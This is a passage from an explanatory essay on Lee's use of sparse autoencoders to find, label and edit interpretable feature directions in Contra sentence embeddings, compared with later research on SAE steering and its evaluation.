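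Lee wanted to turn an opaque list of numbers into something that "feels like it can fit in your hand", so that people could build an intuition for what models represent. He wasn't trying to run that kind of test. The demos serve his purpose well. A user who drags a sentence too far sees the text become incoherent at once, and may think of something worth measuring. By March 2024 Lee had himself identified a limit of starting from a chosen attribute. He said that many ways of controlling language models begin with "us assuming what the model knows". For example, a person who computes a direction for shortness has already decided that shortness is something to look for.

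Later research measures how a latent space is organised instead of relying on selected edits. In *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*, a University of Manchester thesis, Zhang (2026) studies short explanations of scientific facts. Zhang groups sentences by the word that fills a given role, such as "animal" as the one performing the action, and uses several standard classifiers to test how well the groups separate in latent space. Zhang starts with Optimus, an autoencoder that combines two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, then attaches a small invertible network to the frozen autoencoder and trains that network with the group labels. After this training, the groups separated better and interpolation made more localised changes to sentences. Zhang also scores the smoothness of interpolations, which is useful because a list of unique sentences doesn't show how often neighbouring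 points decode to the same one.

If labels could improve the separation this much, Optimus's original training had left some of these meanings entangled. Contra is a different model, but its training also used no labels for length or sentiment, so Lee's directions could easily have the same problem. Averaging over carefully matched examples can reduce the problem, but only for differences that whoever chose the examples thought to balance.

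## Finding directions without choosing them first

In Prism, a project he did mostly between December 2023 and February 2024 and updated in June 2024, Lee trained a second network to find recurring directions in Contra's embeddings, and then asked what each direction meant. He found thousands of attributes this way, including whether a sentence starts with "Despite". The centroid method would probably have missed that one, because it starts from an attribute someone has chosen, and nobody would think to choose it.

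### Packing many features into one vector

A space of 1,024 dimensions has room for only 1,024 directions at right angles to one another, which seems too few for every topic, tone and turn of phrase in English. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more attributes than this by using directions that overlap. This can work because attributes are sparse, meaning any one sentence has only a few of them. Lee's example is cooking and memory allocation in the programming language C++, which can share space because they rarely come up together.

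Two dimensions can represent three topics. For example, cooking, programming and sailing can each be an arrow of length 1, with all three drawn from the same point, 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is −0.5. A text about cooking alone scores 1 for cooking and −0.5 for the other two, so counting negative scores as zero leaves only cooking. A text about cooking at sea is the sum of the cooking and sailing arrows, and it scores only 0.5 for each. The scheme works as long as such mixtures are rare.

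A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the packing. It turns an embedding z into a much longer list of activations f, most of them zero, and rebuilds the embedding from that list:

f = ReLU(E(z − c) + b)

ẑ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, E and D are learned matrices, and b and c are learned offsets. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, so ẑ is a sum of a few directions, weighted by their activations, plus the offset. Training minimises

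L = average of ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The squared distance penalises a poor reconstruction. The term ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the activations, and λ sets how strongly that sum is penalised. Suppose an embedding, after subtracting the offset, is exactly a times one direction of length 1. The activation that minimises the loss is then a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. The penalty removes weak features, as intended, but it also shrinks the activations of strong ones. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this shrinkage by keeping a fixed number of the largest activations and setting the rest to zero.

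Lee split MiniPile, a medium-sized English dataset, into about 31 million sentences, embedded each one with Contra and trained SAEs on the embeddings for two passes. He tried dictionaries 8, 16, 32 and 64 times the size of the embedding, but only the 8x ones worked well. For the model with 1,024-number embeddings, that means about 8,000 features. Lee thought the larger dictionaries needed different training settings, which he didn't have time to explore. They may also have been too large. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on pairs of images that differed in exactly one attribute and found that moderate dictionary sizes gave the most interpretable features. Their result comes from image embeddings, so it is only weak evidence about Contra.

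Lee says nobody else was applying SAEs to embeddings when he began, though the basic idea was older. In *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018), Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues took embeddings of 500 numbers each from a sentence autoencoder and computed a dictionary of 2,000 directions. Each sentence could use only a few of these directions. They solved for the dictionary directly instead of training an SAE.

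### Naming the features

The SAE's directions come without names. To name one, Lee showed GPT-4 up to 50 sentences with the highest activations for it, along with sentences that didn't activate it, and asked for the most specific attribute that only the activating sentences shared. GPT-4 then estimated how many sentences of each kind fitted its label:

confidence = share of high-activation sentences that fit − share of low-activation sentences that fit

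The subtraction filters out labels like "Coherent, factual English sentences", which GPT-4 often produced. If such a label fits 98% of the high-activation sentences and 97% of the others, its confidence is 0.01. A label about railways that fits 95% of the high-activation sentences and 1% of the others has a confidence of 0.94.

Lee found that the score agreed with his own judgment, and it took little enough compute that he could use it to compare whole training runs. But the test is easy to pass, because most sentences that don't activate a feature are about something else entirely. The label "railways" would score well even for a feature that responds only to steam locomotives. Lee acknowledged that the labels also ignore weaker activations, where a feature may respond to something different. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies of SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders for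 Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They class the evidence for a label as weak if it consists only of selected activating examples. For stronger evidence they want near misses, such as sentences about trams for the "railways" label.

The labels in Lee's gallery cover baking, astrophysics, JavaScript code, comma-separated adjectives, and the numbers 12 and 13. Some features track spelling more than meaning, such as one of Lee's that responds to text starting with the letter L. In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, Shin and Kim (2026) found a feature in a search model that activates for Ajax the football club, Ajax the warship and Ajax the Greek hero. Another activates for both the Rosetta translation software and a school called Rosemont. Contra's "TomatoBox" error had already suggested that embeddings encode rough spelling, and these features isolate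 some of that information.

Larger versions of Contra had more specific features. The smallest had a single feature for God, the Bible and Jesus, while the largest had separate ones for Bible verses with and without their numbers. Lee attributes this to the size of the model, but the dictionary also grew, from about 4,000 features to about 16,000, because he kept it at eight times the size of the embedding. O'Neill and colleagues kept the embedding model fixed, enlarged only the SAE, and also saw features split. A general feature for periodicity in astronomy remained, and the largest SAE added one for a particular kind of oscillation in blazars. What counts as a single feature therefore depends partly on how many features the SAE has room for.

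### Three ways to make the same edit

Lee tested his edits on a two-sentence description of his own research, which ends with the hope of making people "clearer thinkers and more prolific dreamers". He edited it in three ways, using a feature labelled "Nautical terms and situations".

Plain addition moves the embedding along the feature's direction, as with a centroid direction. In the output, sailors and engineers make "more fragile and colorful vessels", and little of the original wording is left. Lee lists this edit at a strength of 2, where the edited vector's similarity to the original can fall to about 0.45, so one would expect a heavy loss of wording.

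What Lee calls SAE intervention makes the change inside the list of activations:

1. The SAE encodes the embedding as f and rebuilds it as ẑ. Lee keeps the residual, z − ẑ, which is the part the SAE failed to reproduce.
2. He changes the nautical activation from its current value fᵢ to the value he wants, v.
3. The SAE decodes the edited list, and he adds the residual back.

This time the research helps crews become "more brilliant navigators", and "software" survives from the original. Lee expected a cleaner edit because the SAE has learned to separate overlapping features. But write f′ for the edited list and dᵢ for the nautical direction, and almost everything cancels:

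z′ = (Df′ + c) + (z − Df − c) = z + (v − fᵢ)dᵢ

This is the same as adding dᵢ with a strength of v − fᵢ, as O'Neill et al. and Lamsiyah et al. both point out. A passage about software probably has a nautical activation of zero, so setting the activation to 2 would be the same as adding 2dᵢ. In that case, the difference between Lee's two outputs must come from unequal strengths, some other detail of his code or the decoder's random word choices, rather than from the SAE's ability to separate features.

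Lee's third method, which he named feature gradients, really does change the direction of the edit. It starts from the result of plain addition and then adjusts the embedding by gradient descent to minimise

‖f(z′) − f*‖²

Here f(z′) is the list of activations the SAE computes for the edited embedding, and f* is the list Lee wants. Simply adding the nautical direction also raises any active feature that overlaps with it, perhaps one for travel. Gradient descent can change all the numbers in the embedding, so it can move the embedding slightly away from the travel direction while keeping the nautical feature. After 500 steps, the output ended with "better thinkers and more prolific swimmers", which closely follows the original.

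The code Lee printed for this method takes its target from an argument called original_features but doesn't show where the edit enters that list. If the list held the unedited activations, the descent would pull the embedding back towards the original text and restore its wording. But the output is plainly nautical, so Lee's other code probably put the edited value into the list first, though the printed code isn't enough to confirm this.

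O'Neill and colleagues tested a method similar to feature gradients that optimises the activations instead of the embedding. It brought the activations closer to their targets when it switched a feature on, but not when it switched one off. They measured only the activations, not any resulting text. After making hundreds of edits, Lee had the impression that addition suits broad topics and styles, while feature gradients suit precise changes such as adding a particular word or number. He suggested that broad edits benefit from changing related features too, but he hadn't tested this rigorously.

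### Whether the decoder uses these directions

The most convincing edit in Prism used a feature labelled "Written in French language". Contra was trained on English Wikipedia, yet setting this feature to 2 turned Lee's English description into French. The edit wasn't precise, since the French was broken and drifted into game theory. But neither random word choice nor a general loss of information would turn an English passage into French. SONAR's decoder receives a separate language instruction, and a Spanish direction had no effect on it. Contra's decoder receives no such instruction, so the choice of language has to come from the vector.

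Lee also stacked edits, applying features for historical analysis, sweets and sailing together. The output combined Atlantic shipwrecks, cake decorations and "the more sophisticated craft of sailing and vanilla". All three themes are easy to recognise, as one would expect if the decoder responds to each direction fairly independently. Very little of the original text remains. Three edits of length 1, at right angles to the original embedding and to one another, would lower the cosine similarity between the edited and original embeddings to 1/√(1 + 3) = 0.5.

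Lee took edits like these as suggestive evidence that the features are real units of meaning in the embedding space and not just correlations. The edits show that the decoder can respond to a direction, but not that it normally relies on it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a language-model experiment in which an edit changed the model's answer through a previously inactive route, so the result was misleading about how the model usually reached its answer.

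How often Lee's edits succeed is also unknown. He said that he had picked the examples by hand and hadn't studied the features systematically, and that the method couldn't yet compete with prompting a larger model for general editing. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a few selected successes weak evidence of control, and ask for comparisons with other methods and checks for side effects.

### Later tests on embeddings

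O'Neill and colleagues made some of those comparisons in August 2024. They trained SAEs on OpenAI embeddings of about 425,000 abstracts in astronomy and computer science. One language model labelled each feature, and another used the label to predict which unseen abstracts would activate the feature. The median correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.85 to 0.98 in astronomy and 0.65 to 0.71 in computer science. This is a fairer test than Lee's confidence score because it checks the labels against new texts. The results also support Lee's expectation that the method would work on other companies' embeddings.

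They then edited search queries by turning one feature down and another up. A language model compared the old and new results and tried to pick the changed features from five options. When the edited query had a similarity of 0.75 to the original, the model's accuracy was about 20% higher for feature edits than for queries rewritten by a language model. But O'Neill and colleagues used only features whose labels had predicted activations almost perfectly, so the figure applies to the best features, not typical ones.

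Shin and Kim's search experiments are closer to Lee's demos. Their SAE has 12,288 features. In one example, they set the feature for industrial safety to zero in a query about safety guidelines, and the top result dropped to ninth place while sentences about regulations rose. But they searched with the SAE's reconstruction and didn't add the residual back. The SAE explained about 93% of the variance in the embeddings, so the missing 7% could have caused some of the reordering.

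Both projects edited embeddings to change search results, but neither turned an edited embedding back into text. They support Lee's claim that an SAE can find nameable directions in embeddings, but they don't measure the quality of his rewritten sentences.

### Later tests on language models

Researchers have measured SAE steering mostly by editing a language model's activations while it generates text. With Contra, the edit is made to one finished vector for a whole passage, so those results apply to it only by analogy.

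SAE features did poorly in the best-known comparison. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of making two Gemma models work 500 concepts into their answers. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency, and the combined score was low if any one of these was low. Prompting averaged 0.894, difference-in-means 0.239 and SAE features 0.165. Difference-in-means is another name for Lee's older centroid method, which therefore beat SAE features when the experimenters knew in advance which concept they wanted.

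Wu and colleagues partly blamed poor automatic labels. When they used labelled examples to choose the SAE feature for each concept, its ability to detect the concept rose from 0.695 to 0.917, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, had more success by matching features to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts and choosing a strength for each feature. Their steering came close to the performance of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, but not to that of prompting. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so some of the gain may come from easier concepts.

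*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2026) tests a method that resembles feature gradients. The method optimises SAE activations towards a target while the model is in use. It matched or beat prompting and fixed-direction steering on tasks such as writing safe or short paths through a grid. The target is the average activation of labelled examples, so, as with centroids, someone must choose the attribute first.

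Good labels and successful edits may not show that an SAE has found the model's own features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose directions had to stay close to random starting points. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits, while normal SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. Training could still have moved the directions a long way towards something meaningful, because each one only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point. A direction at that limit can also have a similarity of 0.6 to one at right angles to the starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Even so, the result means that a high confidence score can't establish that the model itself uses a direction. Running the same comparison on Contra's embeddings would show how much Lee's labels depend on the directions his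 SAE learned.

### Heatmaps and sliders

Lee wanted to use the features in a new kind of reading and writing tool. In his June 2024 essay *Synthesizer for thought*, he extends his comparison with sound to the synthesizer, which lets musicians adjust each component wave separately. One prototype colours a document by the strength of a chosen feature. With a feature for water and the natural environment, it highlights the sentences about sailing, the ocean and Manhattan's waterfront in the opening of *Moby-Dick*. Lee imagined a reader doing this with thousands of books at once, looking for passages that mention geopolitical conflict in escalating rhetoric.

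He sketched a writing toolbar with sliders for narrative, quotation and technical content next to the usual bold and italic buttons. Moving the pointer over a control would fan out alternative versions of a sentence like playing cards. Writers could also download a narrative voice from a shared library.

The heatmaps need only a feature that activates in the right places. The sliders also need a decoder that can change one attribute without altering the rest of the paragraph, which the nautical edits didn't achieve. A wrong label would be a problem for both. For example, a heatmap for a football club, built on Shin and Kim's Ajax feature, would also highlight mentions of warships.

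A user also has to choose among 8,000 sliders. In *Revival*, his newsletter of 2 June 2024, Lee wrote that he planned to extend the work to larger text and image models and wanted to try better ways of presenting tens of thousands to millions of features in an interface.
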